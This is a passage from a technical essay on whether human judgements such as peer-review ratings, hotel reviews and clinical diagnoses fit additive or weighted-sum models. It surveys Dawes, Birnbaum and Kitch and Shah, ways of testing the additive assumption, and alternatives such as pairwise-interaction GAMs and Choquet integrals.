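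Dawes gave another reason why sums fit, which is that errors in the criteria make a sharp rule look more linear. Suppose a treatment works only if a patient meets two conditions, each of which half of all patients meet independently. If the records are always right, the best additive model explains 67% of the variance in success, as for the judge who wants both criteria met. Now suppose each entry in the records is wrong one time in five:

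| Conditions met according to the records | Chance that the treatment works |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| One | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |

The effect of one condition used to be 1 or 0, depending on the other condition, and is now 0.48 or 0.12. An additive model explains 85% of the variance predictable from these records.

The ellipses have a different explanation. When a score is the sum of the products of all pairs of $n$ criteria, each criterion multiplies the total of the other $n-1$. That total is large and fairly stable, so the criterion's effect is fairly stable as well. If the criteria are independent with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the interactions divided by that of the main effects is

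$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2(n-1)\mu^2},$$

which shrinks as the number of criteria grows.

Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, suspected that researchers had read too much into this one formula. He generated 1,000 items with scores spread evenly from 1 to 100 and fitted additive models to two kinds of rule. The table gives the share of variance the models explained. Each figure is the square of Fischer's correlation, except the 74%, which comes from a calculation for the product alone.

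| Number of criteria | Sum plus all products of pairs | Sum plus one product of all the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 74% |
| 6 | 97% | 46% |
| 9 | 98% | 23% |

Both rules always reward a higher score, so Yntema and Torgerson's claim is not true in general. It holds when each interaction involves few criteria and none dominates.

Fischer found that the shape of the curves can matter as much. He added up six identical curves, each of which made 92% of its rise in the first quarter of the scale. This rule has no interactions, but a model that replaced the curves with straight lines had a correlation of only 0.71 with it. Matching each curve at three intermediate points and joining them up raised the correlation to 0.97. Evidence that supports an additive model therefore doesn't always justify a linear one.

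Libby (1976) asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time on average, and the weighted sums fitted to their judgements were right about 72% of the time. Dawes knew of no other published exception to the pattern that fitted sums predict better than the judges themselves. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which were highly skewed, and found that 72% of the fitted sums were more accurate than the officers whose judgements they were fitted to.

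Redefining the criteria can also remove an interaction. The number of left shoes and the number of right shoes don't contribute additively to the value of a wardrobe, but the number of pairs may. Fischer uses this example to argue that additive models suit most choices that involve no risk, provided the analyst defines the criteria well.

### Beating the judge or describing the judge

Most of Dawes's table compares predictions with later outcomes, such as grades and diagnoses. These outcomes give a standard independent of the judge, so a model that differs from the judge can be an improvement. But when ICLR reviewers rate a paper, the preference function is whatever rule they use, so a model that departs from that rule is wrong about them. An analyst may still prefer the model's scores, but would need another standard, such as later citations, to say they are better than the reviewers'.

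The literature on linear models often discusses the two aims together, though Dawes and Corrigan (1974), in *Linear Models in Decision Making*, list them as separate uses, along with helping people decide. Hoffman (1960) called the description of a judge by a weighted sum a *paramorphic* representation, meaning that the sum imitates the judge's output, with no claim that the judge adds anything up.

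The results with random weights make it harder to learn about judges from these studies. If random weights predict grades as well as a judge's fitted weights do, the fitted sum's success isn't evidence that it has captured the judge's policy, or that whatever it leaves out is noise. An interaction could be a stable part of how a doctor judges and still be useless for predicting survival. Dawes accepted this in 1972, when he called linear models "lousy models of human judgment" because data fit them too easily.

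### Birnbaum's reply

A high correlation between a model and a judge's ratings might seem to settle the matter, at least if rival models do worse. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, showed with two invented judges that it doesn't. Here is one of them, a clinician who rates how neurotic a patient is from two test scores:

| | First test 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
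| Second test 1 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| Second test 2 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Second test 3 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |

The clinician's rule contains a product and no noise:

$$\text{rating} = 30 + (x_1 - 6)(4 - x_2).$$

A weighted sum has a correlation of 0.930 with these ratings. The multiplicative model researchers used at the time, $ax_1^bx_2^c$, reaches only 0.899 when fitted in the usual way, by regressing the logarithm of the rating on the logarithms of the scores. In that model, the product is zero when a test score is zero, but this clinician's product is zero when the first score is 6. The sum therefore fits better, even though the clinician multiplies.

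This clinician doesn't meet Dawes's condition, because a higher score on the second test raises the rating when the first score is below 6 and lowers it when the first score is above 6. No additive model can reproduce that reversal, with or without a link function. But the interaction accounts for only 3.5 of the 26 units of variance in the table, so an additive model's predictions still correlate highly with the ratings. An analyst who relied on that correlation would miss that the second test's effect changes direction.

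Birnbaum's other judge rates jobs on two cues, each of which takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16:

$$\text{rating} = 14 + \log_2 x_1 + \log_2 x_2.$$

This judge is perfectly additive, but the multiplicative model has a higher correlation (0.998) than the weighted sum (0.933) because the weighted sum is limited to straight lines and the multiplicative model happens to include roughly the right curves. An additive model that allowed curves of any shape would fit exactly.

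Birnbaum used these examples to question two real comparisons of the models. By his account, Einhorn had people rank hypothetical jobs on cues such as income, and the multiplicative model did better for 32 of 37 people. Goldberg compared the models on 29 clinicians who tried to distinguish neurosis from psychosis, and the linear model did better for all of them. These results don't establish that people multiply when they choose jobs and add when they diagnose. Birnbaum notes that people's ratings often rise with the logarithm of a number such as income, which would let the multiplicative model do better even if Einhorn's participants added. Goldberg's clinicians might have multiplied, like the clinician in the table.

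Einhorn's "conjunctive" model is the Cobb-Douglas rule under a different name. It lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another as long as no score is zero, so neither contest tested for vetoes. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) looked for interactions directly, using an analysis of variance of two stockbrokers' ratings of stocks, and found a substantial amount in both. Fischer reports that reviews of the period nevertheless concluded that interactions explain very little of the variance in most judgements. Both findings can be true, because an interaction can be a regular part of a judge's rule and still explain little of the variance.

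Birnbaum's argument does not undermine the claim that linear models are useful in practice, because that claim rests on correlations with outcomes, and a model can be useful without being true. But a high correlation does not justify a conclusion about how people judge. According to Birnbaum (1976), early researchers had also made this inference in studies of intuitive prediction. The same caution applies to critics of the linear model, because a poor fit may come from curved relationships rather than interactions.

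### When the scores cover a narrow range

An additive model does little harm if the items are similar enough. Suppose that one more point of contribution changes the value of a point of soundness by at most $M$. In calculus terms, the mixed second derivative of $f$ is at most $M$ in size. Let the soundness scores cover a range of length $a$ and the contribution scores one of length $b$, and let $(c_1, c_2)$ be the middle of both ranges. Now use the additive model that agrees with the judge whenever either score is in the middle:

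$$g(x_1, x_2) = f(x_1, c_2) + f(c_1, x_2) - f(c_1, c_2).$$

The gap between judge and model is the mixed derivative added up over the rectangle between the middle and the item:

$$f(x_1, x_2) - g(x_1, x_2) = \int_{c_1}^{x_1}\!\int_{c_2}^{x_2} \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,dt\,ds.$$

That rectangle has sides of at most $a/2$ and $b/2$, so no prediction is off by more than

$$\frac{Mab}{4}.$$

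Halving both ranges cuts this bound to a quarter. For the reviewer who multiplies soundness by contribution and halves the result, $M$ is 1/2. If both scores run from 1 to 4, the largest error is 1.125 points. If they run only from 2.5 to 4, it is 0.28 points. (For a product, the bound is exact.)

With more criteria, the bounds for all the pairs add up. We can use this to estimate the error roughly for ICLR. In the 2026 reviews, an extra point on one criterion was worth 0.8 rating points more when the other two criteria were about two points higher. If the change is gradual and the other two criteria contribute equally, $M$ is about 0.2 for each pair. The total error from the three pairs could then be up to 1.35 points over the full scale, but only up to 0.15 points among papers that score 2 or 3 on everything. An additive model might therefore work well for comparing middling papers but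 badly for comparing the best with the worst.

The bound doesn't apply when there is a veto inside the range, because the rating jumps there and no finite $M$ exists. One example is the reviewer who gives a 2 to every paper with soundness below 3 and otherwise adds soundness and contribution. Raising contribution from 2 to 4 adds nothing to the rating if soundness is just below 3, but adds two points if soundness is 3. An additive model must add the same amount in both cases, so its absolute errors on these four papers total at least two points, and at least one is 0.5 or more. This is true however narrow the range of soundness around 3 is. But if every paper has soundness of at least 3, the veto never applies and the additive model is exact.

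### When judgements are few or noisy

Even a real interaction may not be worth estimating. In a least-squares fit to $N$ judgements with noise variance $\sigma^2$, each coefficient adds about $\sigma^2/N$ to the mean squared error. Six criteria form 15 pairs. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the noise has a variance of 0.04, the level in Kitch and Shah's simulations. With 100 judgements, one product term for each pair costs

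$$15 \times \frac{0.04}{100} = 0.006.$$

Leaving out the interaction terms increases prediction error by the variance of the interactions they would have captured. If that variance is less than 0.006, the smaller model predicts better even though it omits real interactions.

Consider a judge whose score is the average of the 15 products of pairs, like the ellipse formula with six criteria. If the criteria vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, each product contributes an interaction with variance $1/144$ before averaging. Dividing each product by 15 divides its variance by 225, so all 15 interactions together have a variance of

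$$15 \times \frac{1}{225} \times \frac{1}{144} \approx 0.0005.$$

With 100 judgements, the product terms cost about 13 times what they bring in. They start to pay only at about 1,300 judgements.

A single strong interaction is worth including in the model, even with 100 judgements, if the analyst knows which two criteria interact. If the judge simply multiplies two of the criteria, the interaction has a variance of 0.007, while estimating one extra term adds 0.0004 to the expected squared error. Searching all 15 pairs for the strongest interaction is riskier, because noise can make the wrong pair look strongest in a small sample.

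Free surfaces add far more estimation error than products. For six criteria with five levels each, they add 240 parameters to the additive model, too many to estimate from 100 judgements by least squares. With 1,000 judgements, they would still add nearly 0.01 to the error. This added error keeps falling as data accumulate, so a good reason for using a sum in a small study may not apply in a large one.

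### When the criteria rise and fall together

If papers with high soundness nearly always have high contribution as well, few papers can show how the two interact. For the judge who requires both of two criteria, suppose that half of all items meet each one, that a share $q$ meets only the first and that an equal share meets only the second. The earlier calculation for correlated criteria then generalises: the best additive model is off by $\tfrac12 - q$ for these mixed items and by $q$ for the rest, which gives a mean squared error of

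$$q\big(\tfrac12 - q\big).$$

If each mixed kind makes up only 1% of the items, the additive model has a mean squared error of 0.0049 and explains 98% of the variance, but its predictions for the mixed items are still off by 0.49.

The additive assumption does no harm as long as new items resemble the old ones. But suppose authors learn that presentation counts and start polishing weak papers, so that criteria that used to be correlated no longer are. If the mixed items rise from 2% to 50% of the total, the old model's mean squared error rises from 0.0049 to 0.12, about 25 times as much. The model now explains only 36% of the variance, although the judge hasn't changed. Refitting it to the new items would roughly halve the error, to 0.0625.

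The old data allow only an imprecise estimate of the interaction, because a sample of 100 contains just one item of each mixed kind. With a noise variance of 0.04, the estimate's standard error is 0.29, compared with 0.08 if the four combinations were equally common. The interaction here has a size of 1, so an analyst who looked for it would probably notice it, but could easily miss one of 0.3.

### What the hotel ratings show

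The criteria in the Tripadvisor reviews leave out much of what makes guests' ratings differ, but the data are plentiful. Kitch and Shah fitted linear regression and their flexible isotonic procedure to 80% of the reviews and tested both on the other 20%. They repeated this separately for three kinds of trip, using reviews from 2014 to 2019.

They report two measures. *Prediction error* is the mean squared gap between a model's predictions and the ratings in the test reviews. *Reducible error* is prediction error minus the lowest prediction error that any isotonic function could have achieved on those reviews. This minimum estimates the noise, so reducible error estimates how far the model is from the guests' collective preference function.

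| Reviews | Prediction error, linear | Prediction error, flexible | Cut | Reducible error, linear | Reducible error, flexible | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2019 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 11.6% | 0.041 | 0.013 | 69.1% |
| Business trips | 0.209 | 0.192 | 8.0% | 0.031 | 0.014 | 54.6% |
| Couples | 0.176 | 0.161 | 8.0% | 0.026 | 0.012 | 54.2% |
| Families | 0.219 | 0.200 | 8.3% | 0.030 | 0.011 | 61.3% |

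The flexible procedure reduces both errors by the same amount, which is 0.028 for all reviews from 2019. The percentage reductions differ because 0.204 of the 0.245 prediction error is irreducible, and the other measure counts only the remaining 0.041.

The estimates of reducible error are probably a little too high. The function with the smallest possible gap is fitted to the test reviews, so it fits some of their noise and makes the irreducible error look smaller than it is. This adds the same amount to both models' reducible errors, so the true percentage cuts are, if anything, larger.

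Whether the linear model is good enough depends on what is being predicted. For a single guest's rating, the noise has a typical size of 0.45 stars, and improving the model barely helps. It helps much more for the average rating of many guests. If 100 guests give a hotel the same six scores and their deviations are independent, the noise variance in their average rating falls from 0.204 to 0.002. The flexible model then has a mean squared error of 0.015, 65% lower than the linear model's 0.043 or so. Even so, the linear model's typical error of 0.2 stars would be acceptable for many purposes.

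Kitch and Shah draw a similar distinction. They think linear regression may suffice for predicting ratings when the data are very noisy, and suggest comparing its error with the irreducible error before switching to a more complex model. But their comparison doesn't include an additive model, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from interactions. With more than 260,000 reviews, an additive model's extra parameters would cause almost no overfitting, but the model might achieve most of the gain or hardly any of it.

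## How can the assumption be tested on real judgements?

Many researchers who fit a weighted sum don't report checking whether it is the right model. In *Common misconceptions held by health researchers when interpreting linear regression assumptions*, Jones, Barnett and Vagenas (2025) took a random sample of health papers published in *PLOS ONE* in 2019 that used linear regression, and two statisticians rated each one. Of the 83 teams that needed to check linearity, 15 checked it directly and another 24 published scatterplots without discussing them. Only two papers discussed the model's errors, which are the best place to look for nonlinearity.

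Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some teams may have made checks they didn't report, and the sample comes from one journal. But the problem also occurs in other journals. Ernst and Albers (2017), in *Regression assumptions in clinical psychology research practice*, found that 92% of the papers using linear regression in twelve clinical psychology journals were unclear about their checks.

### Looking at the errors

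A *residual* is the judge's rating minus the model's prediction. Jones and colleagues recommend plotting the residuals against each criterion and against the predictions, and looking for a bend. When a form allows only a few ratings, the points fall into stripes, so the average residual at each level is easier to read.

Plotting the residuals against one criterion at a time can reveal a threshold but is poor at revealing an interaction. For the judge who requires both of two criteria, the residuals calculated earlier (+1/4 for items that meet both or neither, −1/4 for items that meet one) average zero at every level of each criterion. The plot against the predictions bends, however, because the residuals are positive for the lowest and highest predictions and negative for those in the middle.

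James Ramsey's RESET test, published in 1969, turns that second plot into a calculation. The analyst fits a weighted sum, takes its predictions $\hat y$, and fits the ratings again with powers of $\hat y$ added:

$$\text{rating} = b + a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + c_2\hat y^2 + c_3\hat y^3.$$

If $c_2$ and $c_3$ differ from zero by more than chance would explain, the weighted sum is wrong. For the judge who requires both criteria, $2\hat y^2 - \tfrac18$ reproduces every decision, so the test easily detects this error.

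It doesn't identify the cause, however. The square of a weighted sum contains squares and products together:

$$(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2)^2 = a_1^2x_1^2 + 2a_1a_2x_1x_2 + a_2^2x_2^2.$$

A bent curve, an interaction or a link could each make $c_2$ differ from zero. Kitch and Shah similarly complain that a researcher whose model fails the test learns nothing about which model to use instead.

RESET can also miss strong interactions. Suppose a hotel guest gives one point if the room is both clean and quiet, and another point if the hotel has a pool or a gym. If half of all hotels have each feature, independently of the others, the best weighted sum gives half a point per feature. Among hotels with one or three features, it underrates half and overrates the other half by the same amount. The average residual is therefore zero at every predicted value, so adding powers of the prediction doesn't improve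 the fit. Yet the weighted sum leaves a third of the variance in this guest's scores unexplained.

### Scoring new judgements

A more informative check is to compare several models on judgements that were not used to fit them. For ICLR, an analyst could set aside a quarter of the papers with all their reviews, since reviews of the same paper may share influences that the criteria leave out. The analyst would then fit four models to the rest: a weighted sum, an additive model, a GAM with a learned link, and an additive model with a surface for each pair of criteria.

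If the additive model predicts the new ratings better than the weighted sum, the curves bend. If the surfaces predict better than the additive model, the criteria interact on the rating scale. If the GAM predicts as well as the surfaces, a link can account for the interaction. Kitch and Shah's comparison for ICLR 2026 included no additive model, so it could not distinguish these cases.

Their data could probably do so. Surfaces add 27 parameters to the additive model for this form. With about 57,000 reviews for fitting and a noise variance of 1.25 (Kitch and Shah's estimate for human reviewers in 2024), those parameters would add only 0.0006 to the mean squared error.

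To see how much it helps to compare the models' errors review by review, suppose the larger model is right, the smaller one is off by $\delta$ on some review, and the noise in that review is $w$. The difference between their squared errors is

$$(\delta + w)^2 - w^2 = \delta^2 + 2\delta w.$$

The large term $w^2$ cancels. If $\delta$ is typically 0.1 rating points and the noise is normally distributed, about 2,000 new reviews are enough for the average difference to reach two standard errors. An analyst who treated the two models' errors as independent would need about 250,000.

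A tie between the models is harder to interpret. The smaller model may be right, or there may be too few data to estimate the extra terms. Or the judge may use an interaction among three criteria, which pairwise surfaces can't represent.

### How much of the error is noise?

These comparisons don't show whether the best of the models is good enough. To check, the analyst can subtract the irreducible error, as in the hotel analysis, from the additive model's error on the same test reviews. If the difference is near zero, no isotonic function could predict these ratings much better than the additive model does.

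A small remainder doesn't prove misfit, because the isotonic function behind the irreducible error absorbs some noise. On average it can't absorb more noise than a table with a free value for each combination would, which is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2}{n}$$

for $K$ combinations, $n$ reviews and noise variance $\sigma^2$. For the 27,857 human reviews from ICLR 2024, that is at most 0.003. For the 89 robotic-arm evaluations by people with both kinds of expertise, the 49 possible combinations could absorb up to 55% of the noise, so the benchmark would be of little use.

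In the 2019 hotel reviews, the flexible procedure had an estimated reducible error of 0.013. Its true reducible error can't be negative, so absorbed noise accounts for at most about 0.013. Apart from sampling error, at least 0.028 of the linear model's 0.041 must therefore be real misfit. Running the same calculation for an additive model would show how much of that misfit comes from nonlinear effects of individual variables. The further the result was above 0.013 and the nearer to 0.041, the more of the misfit would be due to interactions.

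The benchmark relies on the isotonic assumption, so if guests dislike the highest level of some criterion, it counts the resulting misfit as noise. When there are only 64 combinations of criterion levels and thousands of reviews, as at ICLR, the analyst can drop the assumption and measure the noise from the spread of ratings within each combination.

### Checking the order of repeated judgements

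A test of order, such as double cancellation, is needed to reject every GAM at once. For two criteria scored at three levels, double cancellation requires only three comparisons. With each paper written as (soundness, contribution), these are (3, 2) against (2, 3), (4, 3) against (3, 4), and (4, 2) against (2, 4). If the sounder paper wins the first two comparisons and loses the third, the choices violate double cancellation.

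Judges are inconsistent, so each question needs to be asked several times. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, cite kidney-allocation data in which people departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on certain repeated comparisons. Suppose a reviewer whose judgements fit a GAM prefers the sounder paper in all three comparisons, but gives the wrong answer 15% of the time. Asking each question once would produce a false violation 13% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer lowers that to under 3%, if the errors are independent. Repetition helps much less when the reviewer is nearly indifferent, because the majority answer is then close to random.

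Passing this test is weak evidence for a GAM. An isotonic judge can rank the nine combinations in 42 different orders without ties, and 36 of them satisfy double cancellation.

Ordinary reviews seldom contain the combinations that these tests need. In the 2024 ICLR reviews, 2 and 3 were the most common scores on each criterion, and papers that are excellent in one respect and poor in another are probably rare. Suppose only 20 of 10,000 reviews give soundness 1 and contribution 4. Any estimate of an interaction that uses this combination has a standard error of at least 0.25 points, however many reviews cover the other combinations. A researcher who chose the papers could reach the same precision with 320 ratings, 80 for each of the four combinations of lowest and highest scores. Reviewers who give such unusual scores may also differ from the rest. A designed study avoids this problem by having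 the same person judge every combination.

### A small study of one reviewer

A researcher could write short descriptions of invented papers and give each one scores on the three criteria. Soundness and contribution would each be 2, 3 or 4, and presentation would be 2 or 4, giving 18 combinations. The reviewer would rate each combination five times, with different titles and topics, in random order over several days. The reviewer would also make each of the three choices above five times with both papers at presentation 2 and five times with both at presentation 4.

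That makes 90 ratings and 30 choices. This is less work than in the kidney study that Keswani and colleagues cite, where participants made 60 choices a day for ten days. Many of those participants weighed the criteria differently from one day to the next, which is a good reason to mix all the combinations into every session.

The table shows which results would count against each class of models. The additive and free pairwise models here have no link.

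| Class | Pattern that would reject it | Invented reviewer who would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Raising soundness from 2 to 3 adds more than raising it from 3 to 4 | The soundness-threshold reviewer |
| Additive | Better soundness adds more at contribution 4 than at contribution 2 | The product reviewer |
| GAM | The choice between (4, 2) and (2, 4) reverses when presentation changes | The reviewer who lets presentation amplify contribution |
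| Product-interaction | At one level of presentation, the choices violate double cancellation | The reviewer whose nine ratings violated it earlier |
| Free pairwise | Soundness and contribution interact more strongly at presentation 4 than at 2 | The reviewer who gives an 8 only if all three scores reach 3 |
| Isotonic | A higher score on some criterion lowers the rating | A reviewer who distrusts polished writing |

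(The product-interaction row assumes that the rating rises with every extra point of soundness or contribution. The same pattern also rejects every GAM.)

If the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of one point, 90 ratings are enough to detect the larger effects. For the threshold reviewer, the effects of the two steps in soundness differ by three points, with a standard error of 0.45. For the product reviewer, better soundness adds two points more at contribution 4 than at a lower contribution score, with a standard error of 0.63. For the reviewer who requires all three scores to reach 3, the interaction between soundness and contribution changes by five points between the two levels of presentation, with a standard error of 1.3.

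Reversals of order are harder to establish, because the researcher must be confident about both comparisons. The reviewer who lets presentation amplify contribution prefers the solid paper by half a point at presentation 2 and the important one by half a point at presentation 4. To show each preference at two standard errors, the researcher would need 32 ratings of each of the four papers. Asking the reviewer to choose directly between papers may be more sensitive, but a reviewer this close to indifference will often answer inconsistently. Even if only 15% of choices are errors, there is a 15% chance that at least one of the six majorities is wrong, so the researcher should repeat any apparent reversal in a new session.

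The study would also leave out papers with a soundness score of 1, so it could miss a veto that applies only at that score. Because the descriptions include scores, the reviewer might add them up, which reviewers don't do when reading a real paper. Even a clear violation among unusual combinations of scores may matter little for predicting ordinary reviews.

### Letting an algorithm choose the questions

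*Active learning* is an alternative to a fixed list of questions, in which an algorithm picks each new question based on the answers so far. This can reduce the number of questions needed, but it requires an assumption about the form of the judge's rule. Keswani and colleagues simulated cases where the assumed rule is a weighted sum but the judge uses a different kind of rule.

Each simulated judge chose between pairs of items with 3 to 15 criteria, typically scored from 1 to 10. After 5 to 50 choices, the researchers tested the learned weights on 1,000 new pairs. They averaged the results over 50 judges in each condition and compared three ways of picking the next pair:

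- at random
- the pair that the current weights came closest to scoring as a tie
- the pair whose answer should reveal most about the weights, according to a Bayesian model

When the judges really were linear, stable and free of noise, both active methods beat random questions in every case.

One group of judges who violated the assumption used shallow decision trees, which apply if-then rules such as giving priority to patients over 50 whatever their exact age. With many criteria, the Bayesian method was only slightly more accurate than asking random questions after 30 choices. With few criteria, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse. All the methods were less accurate when the criteria had many levels than when they were yes-or-no.

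Other judges used a weighted sum plus products of pairs of criteria. The more products the judge used, the less accurate the learned weights became. After 30 choices, active learning still helped if there were far fewer products than criteria, but its advantage disappeared as the number of products grew.

This is probably because both active methods select questions for what the answers would reveal about the weights, not for whether they could show that no set of weights fits. Even with unlimited questions, the learner could at best find the weighted sum closest to the judge's rule. Keswani and colleagues suggest including interactions or trees in the learner's model from the start, though this makes it harder to choose good questions. A simpler precaution is to reserve some questions for a fixed design like the one above, so that the answers can also test the model.

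These simulations show how active learning can fail, but they involved no human judges, so they don't measure how often it does. The Bayesian method kept its advantage even with a lot of noise when the simulated judge had stable weights but made random errors in comparing the totals. It lost nearly all of that advantage when the weights varied from one choice to the next.

### From ratings to reasoning

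Even a model that passes every test may not describe how the reviewer thinks. Suppose two reviewers both rate all 64 combinations as the veto reviewer in the first section does. One checks soundness first and stops reading if it is too low. The other reads everything, adds up the scores, and then marks unsound papers down to 2. Nobody could tell from their ratings, however many they gave, which reviewer used which method.

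Researchers could test the assumption by recording which scores reviewers look at. They might hide each criterion score behind a button and log the clicks. If a reviewer opens the soundness score, sees a 2 and gives a rating without opening anything else, the contribution score can't have affected that rating. The clicks are less informative when a reviewer opens all three scores, because the reviewer may add them, multiply them or ignore one. Having to click may also encourage reviewers to stop early.

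Interviews can suggest which thresholds to test. In the kidney interviews, people mentioned thresholds without prompting, and a reviewer might likewise say that soundness must reach 3. The researcher can then record a prediction, before the study begins, that ratings should jump between soundness 2 and 3 whatever the other scores are. A jump there is better evidence than a threshold found by searching the ratings for one, because the researcher chose the cut-off before seeing the data.

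Interviews may also reveal a criterion missing from the form, such as whether the authors shared their code. No test of the three listed scores would identify it, and if it varies independently of them, its effect would look like noise. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, accuracy fell as more such criteria were missing, and active learning lost its advantage there too.

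## What can replace an additive model, and at what cost?

If a judge's criteria interact, an analyst can add surfaces for the interacting criteria to the additive model, combine the scores differently, or give up formulas and assume only that a better score never lowers the overall judgement. All three options can represent judges that an additive model can't. They differ in how many judgements they need and how easy the result is to read.

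### Surfaces for selected pairs

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) wanted to keep the readable curves of a GAM but predict as well as models that allow interactions. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, they proposed adding surfaces for a small number of pairs of variables. This is the free pairwise model from the first section with most of its surfaces left out.

*InterpretML* (2019) describes one program for fitting such models, the Explainable Boosting Machine. It takes one criterion at a time, fits a small correction to the errors that remain, and adds a fraction of that correction to the criterion's curve. It cycles through the criteria many times, and the steps are so small that the order of the criteria hardly matters. It can also detect pairs of criteria that interact and add a surface for each pair. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018)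 reports that Lou and colleagues got the most accurate results when they built the curves this way from shallow decision trees. Curves built from trees can jump from one level to the next, so they suit judges with thresholds better than smooth curves do.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) lists several successors. Neural additive models replace each curve with a small neural network, and GAMI-Net adds a procedure for selecting interactions. Koike explains that another recent method, GRAND-SLAMIN', learns which few pairs to include while it fits the trees. These methods find the curves and surfaces differently, but a model that includes only pairwise interactions has the same limits however it is fitted.

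Each surface adds nine parameters on the ICLR form and 16 on the hotel form, so three well-chosen pairs of hotel criteria add 48 parameters and all 15 pairs add 240. People usually read a surface as a heat map, with one criterion on each axis and the colour showing what the pair adds to the score. One map is easy to read, but if the ICLR model includes all three pairs, soundness has its own curve and also appears in two maps. A reader then has to combine the curve and both maps to see what better soundness would do for a particular paper.

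Pairwise interactions don't fully capture a judgement that requires three things at once. Suppose a judge accepts an item only if it meets all three yes-or-no criteria, each met independently half the time. The additive model explains 3/7 of the variance, as calculated earlier. The three pairwise terms together account for as much variance as the three main effects, so adding them raises the share explained to 6/7.

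| Criteria met | Judge | Best additive model | Best pairwise model | Best pairwise model that never falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| Two | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| One | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.1 |
| None | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −0.1 |
| Share explained | | 43% | 86% | 77% |

The best pairwise model scores an item that meets no criteria above an item that meets one, although the judge never penalises an item for meeting a criterion. *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (2021) warns of this problem in general: if the interactions can take any form, the fitted function usually falls somewhere when a score rises. Forbidding such falls lowers the share explained to 77% here. The method in *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions* (2021) imposes constraints of this kind and adds a further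 term for interactions among more than two criteria. That term can close the gap, but nobody can draw it as a curve or a map. (For this particular judge, a link is a simpler solution.)

### Weights for sets of criteria

The *Choquet integral* gives weights to sets of criteria as well as to single ones. With two criteria, it starts from the lower score and adds part of the distance to the higher one:

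$$C(x_1, x_2) = \text{lower score} + \mu \times (\text{higher score} - \text{lower score}).$$

Here $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1. In the simplest version it is the same whichever criterion has the higher score. Then $\mu = 0$ gives the minimum, $\mu = \tfrac12$ the average and $\mu = 1$ the maximum:

| Scores | $\mu = 0$ | $\mu = \tfrac14$ | $\mu = \tfrac12$ | $\mu = \tfrac34$ | $\mu = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
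| 2 and 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A judge of this kind prefers the balanced item if $\mu$ is below one third. Birnbaum's rule for impressions of people, which gives extra weight $w$ to the worse adjective, is this formula with $\mu = \tfrac12 - w$.

The parameter can also depend on which criterion is higher. A reviewer might use 0.2 when soundness is higher and 0.6 when contribution is higher. A brilliant idea then makes up for weak evidence more than strong evidence makes up for a weak idea. If the two values add up to 1, the rule is a weighted average. If they add up to less than 1, the criteria reinforce each other, and if they add up to more than 1, each criterion can partly substitute for the other.

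*Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) gives the formula for any number of criteria. The analyst sorts the scores from lowest to highest and multiplies each step up by the weight of the set of criteria that reach it. Take a paper with soundness 4, contribution 3 and presentation 1. All three criteria reach 1, soundness and contribution go on to 3, and soundness alone reaches 4. If the full set has weight 1, the pair has weight 0.7 and soundness alone has weight 0.2, the result is

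$$1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.7 + 1 \times 0.2 = 2.6.$$

The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding a criterion to a set can never lower the set's weight. These conditions ensure the result never falls when a score rises.

When the criteria are yes-or-no, the Choquet integral is the weight of the set of criteria that an item meets. It can represent any isotonic rule, once the analyst stretches and shifts the result to match the judge's scale. This includes a rule that requires all three criteria and a rule that requires every criterion in at least one group. With graded scores it is much more limited. A paper that gets the same score on every criterion gets that score overall, and the weights are the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top, so the formula cannot represent a jump at soundness 3. An analyst can first pass each criterion through a curve, as in an additive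 model, but then has to estimate the curves too.

The curves may be necessary anyway, because the formula compares scores on different criteria. It can compare a paper's soundness score directly with its presentation score when both run from 1 to 4. For a kidney patient, someone has to put two dependents and ten years of life on a common scale before the formula can compare them.

There are $2^d - 2$ weights to estimate for $d$ criteria, which is six for peer review and 62 for hotels. A common simplification keeps only the weights of single criteria and the interactions of pairs. The formula then becomes

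$$C(x) = \sum_i \phi_i x_i - \tfrac12\sum_{i<j} I_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|,$$

where the $\phi_i$ add up to 1 and $I_{ij}$ is positive if two criteria reinforce each other. This is one of the more readable models with interactions, because it is a weighted average minus a penalty for uneven scores (or plus a bonus, if $I_{ij}$ is negative). *CHOQOLATE* (2026), which trains layers of Choquet integrals to classify images, points out that this version gives exact Shapley values. They are the $\phi_i$. Unlike the Shapley shares of predictive power that Kitch and Shah calculate, they describe the rule itself and don't depend on which items are common.

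For the judge who wants all three criteria met, the simplified version does no better than 77%. The last column of the table in the previous subsection shows its predictions.

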